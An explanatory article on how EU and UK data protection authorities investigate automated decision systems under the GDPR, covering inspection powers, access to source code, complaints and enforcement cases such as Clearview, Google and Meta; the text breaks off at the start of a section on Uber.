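# How data protection authorities investigate automated software systems and review their source code

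## Data protection authorities and the software they supervise

A data protection authority is the independent public body that enforces data protection law in a member state of the European Union. The main law it enforces is the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), formally *Regulation (EU) 2016/679 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2016), which has applied since 2018. The GDPR covers any processing of personal data "wholly or partly by automated means". Personal data are any information relating to an identified or identifiable person, and processing includes everything from collecting the data to erasing them. Organisations do most of this by computer. An authority that wants to know what a company or public office does with people's data therefore often has to find out what the software does, which the organisation using it may not know either.

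Article 51 of the Regulation requires each member state to have at least one data protection authority, which it calls a "supervisory authority". Article 52 protects the authority's independence by barring outside influence and requiring the state to give it enough staff, money and technical resources to do its work. Independence matters because the authority also supervises the state. The EU Agency for Fundamental Rights (FRA) interviewed 70 people at authorities in all 27 member states in 2022 and 2023. FRA's *GDPR in practice* (2024) reports that a few of them suggested independence may be at risk where a ministry that runs large databases of personal data also has to approve the authority's budget.

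Article 57 of the GDPR requires authorities to monitor and enforce the regulation, handle complaints, investigate on their own initiative, advise parliaments and governments on draft laws, and explain the rules to the public. Complaining is free, although an authority may charge a fee or refuse to act if it can show that a request is manifestly unfounded or excessive. The staff whom FRA interviewed called supervision their core task, but some said that handling complaints left their authority no capacity for its own investigations. This leaves a gap in the supervision of software, because the people it affects often have nothing concrete to complain about. *Strengthening legal protection against discrimination by algorithms and artificial intelligence* (Zuiderveen Borgesius, 2020) gives the example of a bank whose website automatically refuses a loan. The customer can't see the reason or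 check whether the system refuses a disproportionate share of women.

### Controller, processor and vendor

Suppose that a city pays welfare benefits and wants to find fraud. It licenses a program that gives every recipient a risk score, and the company that makes the program also hosts it on its own servers. (The city is administering benefits here. Police and other authorities that process data to investigate crimes fall outside the GDPR, under a separate directive.)

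The city is the controller, the organisation that decides why and how personal data are processed, because it chose to score its recipients and to use this program to do so. It is the controller even though somebody else wrote the program.

The company is a processor, because it processes the recipients' data on the city's behalf. Article 28 requires a contract under which the company may process the data only on the city's documented instructions, must delete or return the data when the service ends, and must allow audits and inspections by the city or an auditor the city chooses. The city can therefore examine its supplier's operations before any authority investigates, but its access is fairly narrow. The company must give the city the information needed to demonstrate compliance with a processor's obligations, and it could argue that this does not include how the score works.

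A software vendor is a company that makes or licenses software. The GDPR has no such legal category, so a vendor may be a controller, a processor or neither, depending on what it does with the data. If the company in the example delivered a copy of the program to run on the city's own machines, and never saw any records, it would be neither. If it hosted the program and also used the recipients' records for its own purpose of improving the product it sells to other cities, Article 28(10) would make it a controller for that part of the processing, and it would remain a processor for the rest. An investigator has to settle this early, because an authority's powers apply to controllers and processors and are difficult to use against a company that only licenses software.

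Article 25 also requires the controller to ensure "data protection by design", meaning that safeguards such as collecting no more data than necessary have to be part of a system from the start. In this case, the controller bought the system finished. A reform package now under negotiation, the Digital Omnibus, might shift some of this duty. A draft of May 2026, the Council of the EU's *Digital Omnibus* (2026), would extend it to processors as far as it relates to their own obligations. This would cover the company as host of the system, but not a company that only delivers a copy.

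### The controller has to prove compliance

Article 5(1) of the GDPR requires all processing to be lawful, fair and transparent, and to serve a specified purpose. The data must be limited to what that purpose needs, accurate, secure, and kept no longer than necessary. Article 5(2) requires the controller to "be able to demonstrate compliance" with these principles, a duty the GDPR calls accountability.

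For an investigation of software, the second paragraph may matter more than the first. It lets an authority that suspects that the city's program uses irrelevant data ask the city for evidence, instead of having to find out alone how the program works. A city that replies that only the supplier knows already has a problem, whatever the program does, because it can't demonstrate that the processing is fair or that each item of data is necessary.

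Such an answer would draw on documents that several other duties require. Article 30 makes controllers and processors keep a record of their processing and show it to the authority on request, though some organisations of fewer than 250 people are exempt. The controller's record lists purposes, categories of people and data, recipients, transfers abroad and, where possible, time limits for erasure and security measures, but it doesn't have to describe how a program arrives at its results. The data protection impact assessment, a written analysis of a project's risks, comes closer to doing so. It is compulsory where processing is likely to put people's rights at high risk, and Zuiderveen Borgesius notes that the GDPR presumes such a risk in some cases, including fully automated decisions with serious effects on people. However, FRA's interviewees were concerned about how few of these assessments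 organisations carry out, so authorities can't count on finding one.

Accountability has limits as a tool for an authority. It binds the controller, so the party in the example that knows least about the program has to explain it. The city's answer is also only its own account, which the authority may want to check against the system itself. Article 31 obliges both controller and processor to cooperate with the authority on request, but some officials told FRA that getting this cooperation was a recurring difficulty, and FRA recommended a firmer legal obligation.

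### Decisions without a human

Article 22(1) of the GDPR deals directly with automated systems. It gives people the right "not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing" if the decision has legal effects for them or affects them in a similarly significant way. Although the article is worded as a right, Zuiderveen Borgesius reads it as a prohibition with several conditions: there is a decision, it is based solely on automated processing of data, and its effects are serious enough. A decision about a social benefit granted by law has legal effects. A bank's refusal of credit is the usual example of a decision with similarly significant effects.

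A solely automated decision is allowed only if it is necessary for a contract with the person, if EU or national law authorises it and lays down suitable safeguards, or if the person has explicitly consented. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the person can at least state their view, contest the outcome and demand that a human step in. Under all three exceptions, stricter conditions apply if the decision uses sensitive data, such as data on health or ethnic origin. The city in the example would probably need a law authorising its decisions, because it has no ordinary contract with its benefit recipients, and consent must be freely given, which is hard to claim of someone who depends on the payment.

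Most disputes are likely to be about the word "solely" in Article 22. If a score above 80 stops a payment automatically, the article clearly applies. If the score only puts a file on a caseworker's desk, the city will say that a human decides. Zuiderveen Borgesius, writing in 2020, thought it arguable that the rule does not cover a bank employee who refuses a loan on a system's recommendation. The Court of Justice of the EU has since left less room for that argument. In December 2023, in a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, it held that calculating a score can itself be the automated decision if the party that receives the score draws strongly on it. So an authority needs to know what the program does and also what its source code can't show, such as whether caseworkers ever depart from the score and how long they spend on a file.

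The Digital Omnibus, which the European Commission proposed in November 2025, may also change Article 22. EDRi (2026), a network of digital rights organisations, objected that the proposal would move the article away from a prohibition with limited exceptions. EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026) found that an early text from the Council, where member states' governments negotiate, had apparently dropped this restructuring. The Council of the EU's draft of May 2026 still keeps a right not to be subject to solely automated decisions, but it loosens the contract exception so that a company could rely on it even where a human could have taken the same decision.

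None of these changes are law yet, and authorities will work with the existing text until the institutions agree and the changes take effect. The Council agreed its negotiating position on 21 October 2026 (Council of the EU, *Digital rulebook*, 2026). Talks between the institutions cannot begin until the European Parliament settles its own position, according to White (2026) in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*. Rudl (2026), in *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz*, expects Parliament to do so in February 2027.

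### What an inspector can ask for

An investigation needs a more precise term than "the software", because a working system has several parts, which different people may hold. Source code, the human-readable instructions from which developers build a running program, gets the most attention. In an older fraud-scoring program, the code might contain the whole method, such as a rule that adds ten points for a recent change of address. In a newer one, the method may be a learned model, whose behaviour comes mainly from numerical parameters fitted to data rather than from written rules. The code then describes how to run the model, while the parameters mostly determine why one recipient scores higher than another.

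In the city's case an inspector could ask for any of the following:

- Documentation, such as contracts, manuals and impact assessments, shows what the city and the company meant the program to do and which risks they had noticed.
- Source code shows which data the program can read, what it does with them and where it sends the results.
- Configuration, meaning the settings that the city can change without touching the code, shows choices such as the score at which a payment stops.
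- Databases show which personal data the city really holds, about whom and how old they are.
- Logs, the entries that a running system writes about its own activity, show what happened in individual cases, for example when a caseworker opened a file and whether the outcome differed from the score.
- A learned model's parameters show how much weight each input carries if the model is simple, and in a complex one they mainly allow an authority to run the same model itself.
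- Training data show which people and which past decisions the model learned from.

A system's manual, code, configuration and database can contradict one another, and the contradictions are often useful evidence. Suppose that, according to a city's manual, records are deleted after two years, and the code contains a routine to delete them, but the database is full of records from six years ago. The database shows that the city kept data too long. The code and the configuration may explain why, perhaps because somebody switched the routine off.

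Training data deserve a closer look because a fault in them may not show in the code. Zuiderveen Borgesius describes a British medical school that used a program to select applicants in the 1980s. The program had learned from the school's earlier admission files, and it reproduced the bias of the staff behind those decisions against women and people with an immigrant background. An inspector who read the code line by line might have found it competently written, with no rule that discriminated against anyone.

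Zuiderveen Borgesius follows the researchers Rieke, Bogen and Robinson, who found that code audits help most when there is a clearly defined question and a standard to measure the system against. For example, an auditor can tell from the code whether a program reads the nationality field. To find out whether the program flags migrants more often than other people, somebody has to watch it run or test it, because the result depends on the data it processes.

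### A power that never mentions code

An authority that wants source code needs a legal basis for demanding it. Article 58 of the GDPR, Regulation (EU) 2016/679, entitles an authority to see any personal data that a controller or processor holds, together with "all information necessary" for the authority's work. The article also mentions access to data processing equipment, but it does not mention source code, algorithms or models.

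The silence probably reflects drafting style rather than any decision to protect code. Zuiderveen Borgesius points out that data protection law relies on open norms so that legislators need not rewrite it for each new technology, but that such norms can be hard to apply. Here the first difficulty is classifying the items. The city's database plainly consists of personal data. Source code normally contains none, so an authority that demands it has to rely on the words "all information necessary". A learned model is harder to classify. Zuiderveen Borgesius argued in 2020 that data protection law does not apply to a predictive model as such, because a statement like "80% of people in this postcode pay late" is not about any particular person. The Council of the EU, by contrast, accepts in its draft of May 2026 that a model may sometimes retain personal data from its training.

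"All information" is a very broad phrase, and it would be strange if it covered a program's manual but not the program itself. The harder question is whether the code is "necessary". A supplier can argue that the authority could learn what it needs from the documentation, the logs or a test, and for many questions that argument would be reasonable. For others, such as whether a program contains an undocumented function, it is difficult to see what could replace the code. The city may be unable to provide the code even if it wants to. It holds the case files and chose the settings, but it only licensed the program and may never have received the source code, which the supplier may regard as its most valuable secret.

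## The legal powers to demand information, audit and enter premises

An authority that wants to examine a city's fraud-scoring program can write to the city or the company that hosts the program to demand information, or visit the offices of either. Article 58(1) of the GDPR gives every data protection authority in the EU six investigative powers, which cover all of these steps. The article sets out very little procedure, so how an authority enters and inspects premises depends mostly on national law.

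### The six powers

Under point (a), an authority can order a controller or processor to provide any information it requires for its tasks. The order can also go to a representative, the contact that many companies based outside the EU must appoint inside it. The authority only has to connect its request with one of its tasks, which include monitoring compliance with the GDPR, so it doesn't have to suspect a breach. It can presumably also ask for information that no existing document contains, such as a list of every input to the score with a reason for each.

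Point (e), the right of access to personal data and "all information necessary", overlaps with point (a) but differs considerably in practice. When the authority orders the city to provide information, the city writes the answer, whereas access lets the authority's own staff search the database or read the logs. "Necessary" is also a slightly stricter test than "requires" in point (a), though this difference is unlikely to decide many disputes.

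Point (f) covers access to the premises of controllers and processors, "including to any data processing equipment and means". This is the only one of the six powers that the article expressly ties to EU or member state procedural law. Recital 129, part of the explanatory text before the GDPR's articles, gives prior authorisation by a judge as an example of what national law may require. An inspector may therefore need a court order to enter an office in one country but not in another.

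Point (b) allows investigations "in the form of data protection audits". The GDPR doesn't define such an audit or prescribe a method for it. In *Towards a Flexible Framework for Algorithmic Fairness*, Hacker, Wiedemann and Zehlike (2020) take it to include audits of algorithms, for example where an authority suspects that a system discriminates. They mention this in passing without arguing for it, but it is hard to see what else an audit of a scoring program would examine. Point (b) may not give an authority access to anything it could not already get, since an auditor who needs access to the city's database or computers would probably still rely on points (e) and (f).

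The other two powers provide less evidence. Point (c) lets an authority review certifications, which are voluntary certificates that particular processing complies with the GDPR, so it helps only if the city or the company has one. Point (d) lets the authority notify a controller or processor of an alleged infringement, so the city knows what specific allegation to answer.

The six points mention only controllers, processors and their representatives, so they don't cover a company that only delivered a copy of its program. However, Article 58(6) allows member states to add powers, and Italy has used it to extend its authority's powers beyond these parties.

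### Whether the wording covers source code

The argument that these powers include source code starts from their breadth. Code is information about how a system processes data, and Article 58(1) covers "any information" in one place and "all information" in another, with no exception for software. The legislators addressed secrecy in Article 90, which allows member states to adapt points (e) and (f) for organisations under a duty of professional secrecy, such as hospitals or law firms, but they included no similar provision for software companies.

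The phrase "equipment and means" further supports this reading. Servers and laptops are equipment, so "means" should cover something else. The GDPR also defines a controller as the party that decides the purposes and means of the processing, and the program a controller chooses is surely among those means.

Even if point (f) gives an authority access to a program, that access doesn't always include the source code. Developers often compile a program into machine instructions before they deliver it, and keep the readable version themselves. An inspector with full access to a city's server would then find a file that runs but is very difficult to read. If the program is written in a language such as Python, the readable files may well be on the server. Inspectors could therefore obtain the code under point (f) in one city but not in another, depending on the form in which the program was delivered.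 If they can't obtain it this way, the authority has to demand it under point (a) or (e) from a controller or processor that has it.

The argument against demanding source code starts from how much more it reveals than a manual, since it may let a competitor rebuild the product. The EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights protects property and the freedom to conduct a business, and any limit on those rights must have a basis in law and be proportionate. Article 58(4) of the GDPR makes the authority's powers subject to safeguards in line with the Charter, including due process and an effective judicial remedy. Recital 129 adds that each measure should be appropriate, necessary and proportionate in the individual case, and that authorities should avoid superfluous costs and excessive inconvenience.

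Under the recital, authorities should use a broad power with restraint, but legislators don't have to list every kind of information it covers. A company would therefore need a bold reading of the recital to argue that "all information" is too vague a basis for reading source code, and that legislators who want to allow this should say so, as the EU later did in its AI Act.

Recital 129 calls for specific national rules only for access to premises. The company has a stronger argument if it says that the authority does not need the code in this case. The authority can prepare for that objection when it writes a binding order, which the recital says should be in writing and give reasons. Those reasons can cover what the authority wants to find out and why the manual didn't settle it. The authority can also offer to read the code at the company's offices instead of taking a copy.

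The Court of Justice of the EU does not appear to have decided whether Article 58(1) covers source code. The nearest judgment is probably *Case C‑203/22* (2025), which answered questions from a Viennese court about credit scoring. It concerned an individual's right to meaningful information about the logic of an automated decision, and what happens when the company objects that the information is a trade secret. According to the law firm CMS, an authority or court can require the company to give it the disputed information, and then weighs the interests to decide how much the individual may see.

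This ruling helps authorities by analogy. If a company must show an authority its secrets so that one person can get an explanation, it seems odd that the company could withhold them from an investigation that concerns thousands of people. But the Court was interpreting the individual's right of access in Article 15, and explaining one credit score may require far less than the full code.

### France: access to "computer programs"

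French law goes further than the GDPR's wording. As it stood in June 2019, Article 19 of the French Data Protection Act gives agents of the French authority, the CNIL, access to computer programs and data. They can also ask for either to be transcribed into documents they can use directly. They must keep the material confidential from third parties, and outside experts can assist them at the request of the CNIL's chair. *La loi Informatique et Liberté LIL4 et les décrets*, an annotated edition by AFCDP, an association of data protection officers, reproduces this version of the Act.

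The article doesn't contain the words "source code", so a company might argue that a "program" is only the installed product. The right to a transcription weakens this argument, because it is meant to give officials something they can read. The Act also lets an organisation invoke only three kinds of secrecy against inspectors: lawyer-client communications, journalists' sources and, under certain conditions, medical confidentiality.

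The CNIL's *Charte des contrôles* (2020), a charter that explains inspections to the organisations that may face one, describes four forms, which the CNIL can combine:

- In an on-site inspection, agents visit the controller or processor.
- In a hearing, representatives of the organisation come to the CNIL's offices to answer questions, and may have to open their computer systems from there.
- In an online inspection, agents examine a website, app or connected product from their own desks. They can use an assumed identity and can look at data that somebody has exposed by mistake.
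- In a document-based inspection, the organisation answers a questionnaire by a deadline and attaches evidence.

An online inspection can show what data a website collects and which other companies receive it, but it normally can't show what a program does on the organisation's own servers. The CNIL would need one of the other forms of inspection to examine the city's scoring program.

The CNIL usually makes on-site visits without warning. Its agents can enter between 6:00 and 21:00, and can stay past 21:00 if the visit has already started. They must inform the public prosecutor beforehand. The team normally has at least two members, a lawyer and an information systems auditor. Agents can't take part if they have had an interest in the organisation in the previous three years. On arrival, the team hands over the CNIL chair's decision ordering the inspection.

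The CNIL's inspectors must also tell the person in charge of the premises about the right to object to the visit. If the person objects, the CNIL can ask a judge, the *juge des libertés et de la détention*, to authorise the visit anyway. It can also seek authorisation in advance if the matter is urgent, the suspected facts are serious, or somebody might destroy or hide documents, in which case the person can't object. Ministries and other state bodies without legal personality have no right to object. Visiting a private home always requires the judge's permission. The judge supervises any visit they authorise and can suspend or stop it.

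Once inside, the agents interview staff, examine systems and copy documents. They can also use a computer on the premises to copy data that a service provider holds elsewhere. In the city's case, an agent at a caseworker's desk could copy benefit records from the company's server without visiting the company. However, a caseworker's account would rarely give access to the source code.

At the end of the visit, the agents write a factual report with an inventory of what they collected. The person in charge reads it, adds any comments and signs it, and the agents note any refusal to sign. The report may set a deadline for items the organisation couldn't produce that day, such as contracts or database extracts. The agents could handle a request for source code in the same way, which would give a city time to ask its supplier.

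### Italy, Germany and Ireland

Italy's Privacy Code lets the national authority, the Garante, request information from more people than the GDPR does. Article 157 covers controllers and processors, and also the individuals concerned and third parties, so a vendor that never handled personal data could receive a request for information or documents. Article 158 allows inspections where the processing takes place and in other places where the Garante needs to gather facts. The Garante needs the occupier's informed consent or a court's authorisation only for homes and similar private places, so an Italian company has no equivalent of the French right to object.

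The Garante can call on other state bodies for help. It regularly works with a specialised privacy unit of the Guardia di Finanza, a police force with military status that mainly investigates financial crime. This gives a fairly small authority access to trained investigators across the country. The Garante has also used its inspection powers to investigate automated management, notably at the delivery company Foodinho.

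German law stays closer to the GDPR's text. Section 40 of the Federal Data Protection Act requires companies to give the authority the information it needs for its tasks. Companies must also let officials enter business premises and access all data processing equipment. A person may refuse to answer a question if the answer would expose them to prosecution. The section does not mention programs or source code, so a German authority that wants code has to argue that "information" and "equipment" cover it.

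Germany also divides supervision among several authorities. Those of the 16 federal states supervise most private companies and their own state's public bodies, while a federal commissioner supervises federal bodies. If the city in the example were German, the authority's powers would come from the GDPR and the state's data protection act.

The Irish rules matter beyond Ireland because many large technology companies have their main EU establishment there, which makes the Irish Data Protection Commission their lead authority. Under Ireland's Data Protection Act 2018, authorised officers can enter business premises, search them and require people to produce records. They can apply to a District Court judge for a warrant, and need one to enter a home without consent. The Commission can also demand information by formal notice.

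Section 135 of the Irish Act also lets the Commission require a controller or processor to provide a report by an independent reviewer. This suits complicated software, because a reviewer with the right skills could study a scoring system for weeks, which an officer on a one-day visit cannot do. The Commission would still have to check the report, since the organisation under investigation pays for it.

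### The United Kingdom

The UK kept its own version of the GDPR when it left the EU, and Article 58 of that version lists the same six powers in almost the same words. Since 30 September 2026, these powers have belonged to the Information Commission, which replaced the Information Commissioner. The UK text no longer contains the safeguards of Article 58(4) and refers instead to section 115 of the UK's Data Protection Act 2018.

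British law requires the Information Commission to follow particular procedures when it uses its broad powers. It must issue an information notice to order a company to provide information, and an assessment notice to audit one. An assessment notice can require the company to admit the Commission's staff, show them documents and equipment, and let them watch the processing. Outside an audit, the Commission needs a judge's warrant to enter premises. A British company therefore usually receives a formal document that states what the regulator wants and how to appeal, whereas a French company may first learn of an investigation when the regulator's agents arrive.

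The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 expanded these powers in three ways relevant to software. The regulator can now use an information notice to demand specific documents as well as information. It can use an interview notice to require current and former staff to attend and answer questions, and these could include the engineer who built a system and has since left. It can also use an assessment notice to require the company to commission and pay for a report by a person the regulator has approved.

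The commissioned report resembles the Irish one and may be the most useful of the additions. Hacker and colleagues warned in 2020 that authorities are short of resources and that some may lack the technical skill to audit complex AI systems. A regulator that can order an expert report needs fewer technical experts on its staff, but it must still know enough to ask the right questions. But assessment notices bind only controllers and processors, so a company that merely licensed its software could still refuse to show the expert its code.

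### What a refusal costs

Article 83(4) of the GDPR allows fines for breaching the Article 31 duty to cooperate of up to €10 million or, for a business, 2% of worldwide annual turnover if that is higher. Article 83(5)(e) doubles both limits, to €20 million or 4%, for "failure to provide access in violation of Article 58(1)".

The word "access" leaves some room for dispute. It appears in points (e) and (f) of Article 58(1), but point (a) covers orders to "provide" information. A company that ignored a questionnaire could argue that it had not denied anyone access, so only the lower limit applied. An authority can avoid much of this argument by basing its demand for code on both points (a) and (e).

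The GDPR lets each member state decide whether data protection authorities can fine public bodies, and how much. The French Act exempts processing by the State from fines, but a city does not count as part of the State for this purpose, so the CNIL could fine it. Germany exempts its federal authorities from fines.

France also treats obstruction as a crime, punishable by up to one year in prison and a fine of €15,000. According to the CNIL charter, the offence covers resisting a visit that a judge has authorised, and refusing to hand over relevant information, hiding it or destroying it. It also covers supplying information that doesn't match the records as they stood at the time of the request, or that isn't in a directly accessible form. A company that deliberately scrambled its code before handing it over might be caught by the requirement for a directly accessible form. Ireland's maximum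 penalty for obstructing an authorised officer is much higher, at five years in prison and a fine of €250,000.

Fines for non-cooperation can be small. In 2020 the Polish authority, UODO, fined the country's Surveyor General 100,000 złoty, then about €22,000, for denying inspectors access to premises, equipment and information during an inspection concerning a public map portal. The fine was far below the GDPR's limits, but it was the most that Polish law allowed against a public body of this kind.

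Clearview AI, an American company that sells a facial recognition search engine, answered the CNIL's questionnaire only in part and did not respond to a formal notice. In October 2022 the CNIL fined it €20 million for failing to cooperate under Article 31, collecting people's photographs unlawfully and not respecting their rights. Because the fine covered all three violations, we can't tell from it how large a fine for non-cooperation alone would have been. The CNIL also ordered Clearview to stop collecting data on people in France without a legal basis and to delete what it held, with a penalty of €100,000 for each day of delay after two months. In 2023 it demanded €5.2 million under that penalty because Clearview had sent no proof of compliance.

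Unlike Clearview, a city that can't produce source code because it never received any has not refused access to anything it holds. If it has answered every other question, a fine for non-cooperation would be hard to justify. The authority would have to turn to the company that supplied the software. If the company hosts the program, it is a processor and risks the same fines as the city if it refuses. A company that only delivered a copy has no duty under Article 58(1).

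## How a complaint becomes an investigation

Suppose the city's program gives a benefit recipient a high score and her payment stops. She suspects that no human looked at her case, but she can't prove it. Article 77 of the GDPR lets her complain to a data protection authority, in particular the one where she lives or works, or where she thinks the violation happened. She has to claim that the processing of her own data breaks the GDPR, but she doesn't have to show how the program works, because the authority can find that out using its powers under Article 58(1).

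Under Article 80 of the GDPR, a complainant can also ask a non-profit organisation active in data protection to complain for them. This can help a lot where software is involved, because an association with a few hundred cases may notice that all the payments stopped on the same night, while a single recipient knows only that their own did. In 2018 the French organisation La Quadrature du Net complained to the CNIL about LinkedIn on behalf of 8,540 users, according to Irish Legal News' *Court determines preliminary issues in LinkedIn appeal of 2024 DPC decision*. Member states may also allow such organisations to complain without a mandate, which would help people who don't know that a program has scored them.

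### What the authority owes the complainant

Article 57(1)(f) of the GDPR requires the authority to investigate a complaint "to the extent appropriate" and to inform the complainant of progress and the outcome within a reasonable period. The authority therefore decides whether a letter to the organization is enough or whether the case calls for an inspection. If the authority doesn't handle the complaint, or tells the complainant nothing for three months, Article 78(2) lets the complainant go to court. A short progress letter satisfies the three-month rule, so it does little to speed up a decision.

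Article 78(1) also gives the complainant a remedy against a binding decision, such as a rejection of her complaint. In December 2023, in joined cases C-26/22 and C-64/22, the Court of Justice settled how closely a court may examine such a decision. Courts had released two people in the German state of Hesse from their remaining debts after insolvency. The public insolvency register showed this for six months, but the credit agency SCHUFA copied the entries and kept them for three years. The Hessian authority rejected the two people's complaints, then argued that a complaint resembles a petition, so a court may check only whether the authority dealt with it and reported the result.

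The Court disagreed and held that a decision on a complaint is subject to full judicial review, so judges can examine whether the authority got the facts and the law right. The authority retains some discretion over how it investigates, and a court checks that it stayed within the limits of that discretion. The benefit recipient therefore probably could not get a judge to order a review of the program's source code. She would have a better chance of arguing that the authority did not investigate with due diligence if it relied on the city's manual alone.

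A complainant may also win her case and see no penalty. In C-768/21, decided in September 2024, an employee of a German savings bank had looked at a customer's data several times without authorisation. The bank disciplined the employee, who confirmed in writing that she had not copied the data or passed them on. The customer wanted the authority to fine the bank. The EU Court of Justice held that an authority does not have to use a corrective power every time it finds a violation. In exceptional cases, it may refrain if a measure is not appropriate, necessary or proportionate, for example because the controller has already ended the violation and taken steps to prevent another.

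Authorities may refuse excessive complaints, but the EU Court of Justice made this difficult in January 2025 (C-416/23). An Austrian had sent the national authority 77 complaints about different controllers in about 20 months, and the authority refused to deal with a further one. The Court held that the number of complaints alone does not make them excessive. The authority must also show that the person intends to abuse the procedure. If it does, it may charge a fee or refuse the complaint, but it must give reasons and its choice must be proportionate.

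This protects people who file many complaints because many automated systems make decisions about them, but it also leaves authorities with few ways to limit their workload. In July 2026 the European Data Protection Board, which includes all the national authorities, warned that the volume of complaints, driven partly by AI, was straining its members' resources, according to PPC Land's *Dutch regulator fines Uber 825 million euros over automated driver blocking*.

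### Inquiries on the authority's own initiative

An authority can also investigate without a complaint from an affected person. Irish law calls this an own-volition inquiry. In February 2020, Ireland's Data Protection Commission opened one into Google's use of location data after several consumer organisations complained, including the European umbrella group BEUC. On 21 September 2026, it announced fines totalling €403 million and gave Google six months to bring its processing into compliance (Data Protection Commission, 2026).

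In an inquiry of its own, an authority can define the subject itself. The Commission chose three features of Google's products:

- Web & App Activity is an account setting that lets Google use records of what people do on its sites and apps, including searches and location.
- Location History is an optional service that works out which places people visited and how they travelled between them.
- Location Accuracy is an Android function that finds a device's position more precisely than GPS alone.

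The Commission also limited the inquiry to the period from 25 May 2018, when the GDPR began to apply, to 4 February 2020. A fixed period is practical because a company like Google changes its software all the time. But it means the 2026 decision covers how the features worked more than six years earlier.

The Commission found that Google had processed location data unlawfully and unfairly in the first two features and had broken the rules on how long to keep it. It also found that Google had not been transparent enough about any of the three features. For the third, Location Accuracy, it found that Google could not demonstrate that its processing was lawful, fair and transparent. This application of the accountability principle may be the most useful part of the decision for other authorities, because the Commission did not have to prove that the feature itself did something unlawful.

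The announcement does not describe the evidence, so it does not show whether investigators examined any code. The Commission said the full decision would follow.

### From one complaint to every user

A company facing a single complaint may object if the authority starts to examine how it treats everyone else. Meta made this objection in the Irish High Court and lost on 21 May 2026 ([2026] IEHC 323). PPC Land's *Irish High Court throws out Meta's challenge to €360-430m DPC fine* is the most detailed account of the judgment.

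The case began on 25 May 2018, when the researcher Michael Veale asked Facebook for the raw data it held about him in Hive, its internal data warehouse. He wanted to know whether websites he had visited, including some that sold medicinal products, had passed his browsing data to Facebook. Facebook refused, and he complained to the Irish Commission in July.

Facebook defended itself largely on technical grounds, saying that Hive stores entries in chronological order, not by user, so finding one person's data would mean searching every table back to the day he opened his account. In a written answer, it gave the Commission the size of the warehouse, the processor time needed to search one gigabyte and the number of servers a full search would take. The Commission's detailed technical evidence therefore came from the company it was investigating.

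In October 2025 the Commission sent Meta, as the company was by then called, a preliminary draft decision. The Commission regarded the reply to Veale as a blanket refusal that could affect any user. It proposed a reprimand, an order covering Meta's general practice on access requests, and a fine of €360 million to €430 million. It based that range on Facebook's 235 million monthly users in the European Economic Area (the EU plus Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway).

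Meta argued that a complaint sets the limits of the inquiry. It said the Commission had turned Veale's case into an own-volition inquiry without saying so, and that Meta had never had a chance to defend itself against allegations about all its users. It also said the Commission had led it to expect measures concerning only Veale.

Justice Siobhán Phelan rejected every ground. She found that the GDPR and the Irish Act give the Commission the same powers of investigation and correction whether or not an inquiry starts from a complaint. She relied particularly on Article 83 of the GDPR, which requires an authority setting a fine to consider how many people the violation affected. An authority could hardly do so if it had to ignore everyone except the complainant. On fairness, she found that Meta had known since 2018 that a fine was possible, because the notice that opened the inquiry had mentioned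 one.

The argument from Article 83 seems strong, but the ruling has limits. According to the Law Society of Ireland's *Meta's challenge to DPC draft decision fails* (2026), one user's complaint can raise systemic issues only if the user is personally affected. According to The Irish Times' *Meta loses High Court challenge to possible €430m fine* (2026), the wider issues must also arise from the facts of the case. The judgment binds only Irish courts, but if courts elsewhere follow the same approach, a complaint about one stopped benefit payment could lead to an order on how the city scores all recipients. It would hardly justify an investigation of the city's parking cameras, for which the authority would need to open a separate inquiry.

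### Cases that cross borders

Even after the ruling, the Commission could not simply adopt its draft, because Facebook has users throughout Europe. The GDPR handles cross-border cases through a procedure called the one-stop-shop. A company deals only with its lead authority, the one in the country of its main EU establishment, while people can still complain to the authority in their own country. The city's program would not go through this procedure, because under Article 55 public bodies carrying out public tasks are supervised by their own country's authority.

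A case normally passes through three stages:

1. The authority that received the complaint sends it to the lead authority. The lead authority investigates and shares relevant information with the other authorities concerned, such as those in countries where the processing substantially affects people.
2. The lead authority sends the others a draft decision. They have four weeks to raise a "relevant and reasoned objection", for example that the draft overlooks a violation. If the lead authority revises the draft, they have two weeks to object again.
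3. If the lead authority does not accept an objection, the dispute goes to the European Data Protection Board. The Board has one month to adopt a binding decision by a two-thirds majority, and can take a second month if the subject is complex. The lead authority must then base its final decision on the Board's.

Other authorities can also use this procedure to get a more thorough investigation. In 2018 three people complained about Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp with the support of the privacy organisation noyb. The Board later told the Irish Commission to investigate further how Meta used sensitive data, and the Commission went to court, arguing that the Board had no power to order this. The EU's General Court sided with the Board on 29 January 2025, as Tierney describes in *Meta's data practices under scrutiny*. An authority that thinks the lead authority relied too much on a company's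 own documents could presumably press for more technical evidence in the same way. Companies can challenge the Board's binding decisions in the EU courts, as the law firm DAC Beachcroft explains in its analysis of a case that WhatsApp brought.

Where a party can challenge the decision in court depends on the outcome. If the authorities find against the company, the lead authority issues the decision, and the company has to challenge it in that authority's country. If they dismiss the complaint, the authority that first received it issues the dismissal, so the complainant can go to court at home.

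The procedure is slow, so Article 66 provides an exception for urgent cases. An authority that sees an urgent need to protect people can take provisional measures in its own country for up to three months, and can ask the Board for an urgent binding decision. In July 2023, Norway's authority used the exception to temporarily ban Meta from certain kinds of targeted advertising. In October the Board instructed the Irish Commission to impose a ban across the European Economic Area.

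### New deadlines from 2027

The GDPR sets deadlines for objections but not for the investigation. Veale's complaint took more than seven years to reach a preliminary draft, partly because of the pandemic and several changes of lead investigator. In November 2025, the EU adopted Regulation (EU) 2025/2518, which adds procedural rules for cross-border cases and will apply from 2 April 2027.

Under the new rules, the lead authority generally has 15 months to investigate and submit its draft decision. It can extend this by up to 12 months if a case is especially complex. Straightforward cases can follow a simpler cooperation procedure with a 12-month limit. The regulation also standardizes what a complaint must contain. Authorities will be able to close a case early if the company has ended the violation and the complainant does not object.

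Fifteen months may be barely enough time to investigate a complicated system, especially if the company spends several of them disputing requests for information. But an authority that takes seven years will probably find that the company has replaced much of the software in the meantime.

### One complaint and three fines: Uber

The Dutch authority, the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, has fined Uber three times over complaints from a single group of French drivers. On 12 June 2020 the Ligue des droits de l'Homme, a French human rights organisation, complained to the CNIL on behalf of 21 drivers. Another 151 joined later, for a total of 172, although recent official summaries give the number as 171. *Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions* (Sterling, 2026) reports that the Swiss group PersonalData.io had helped the drivers seek data about the algorithmic decisions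 that affected their work.

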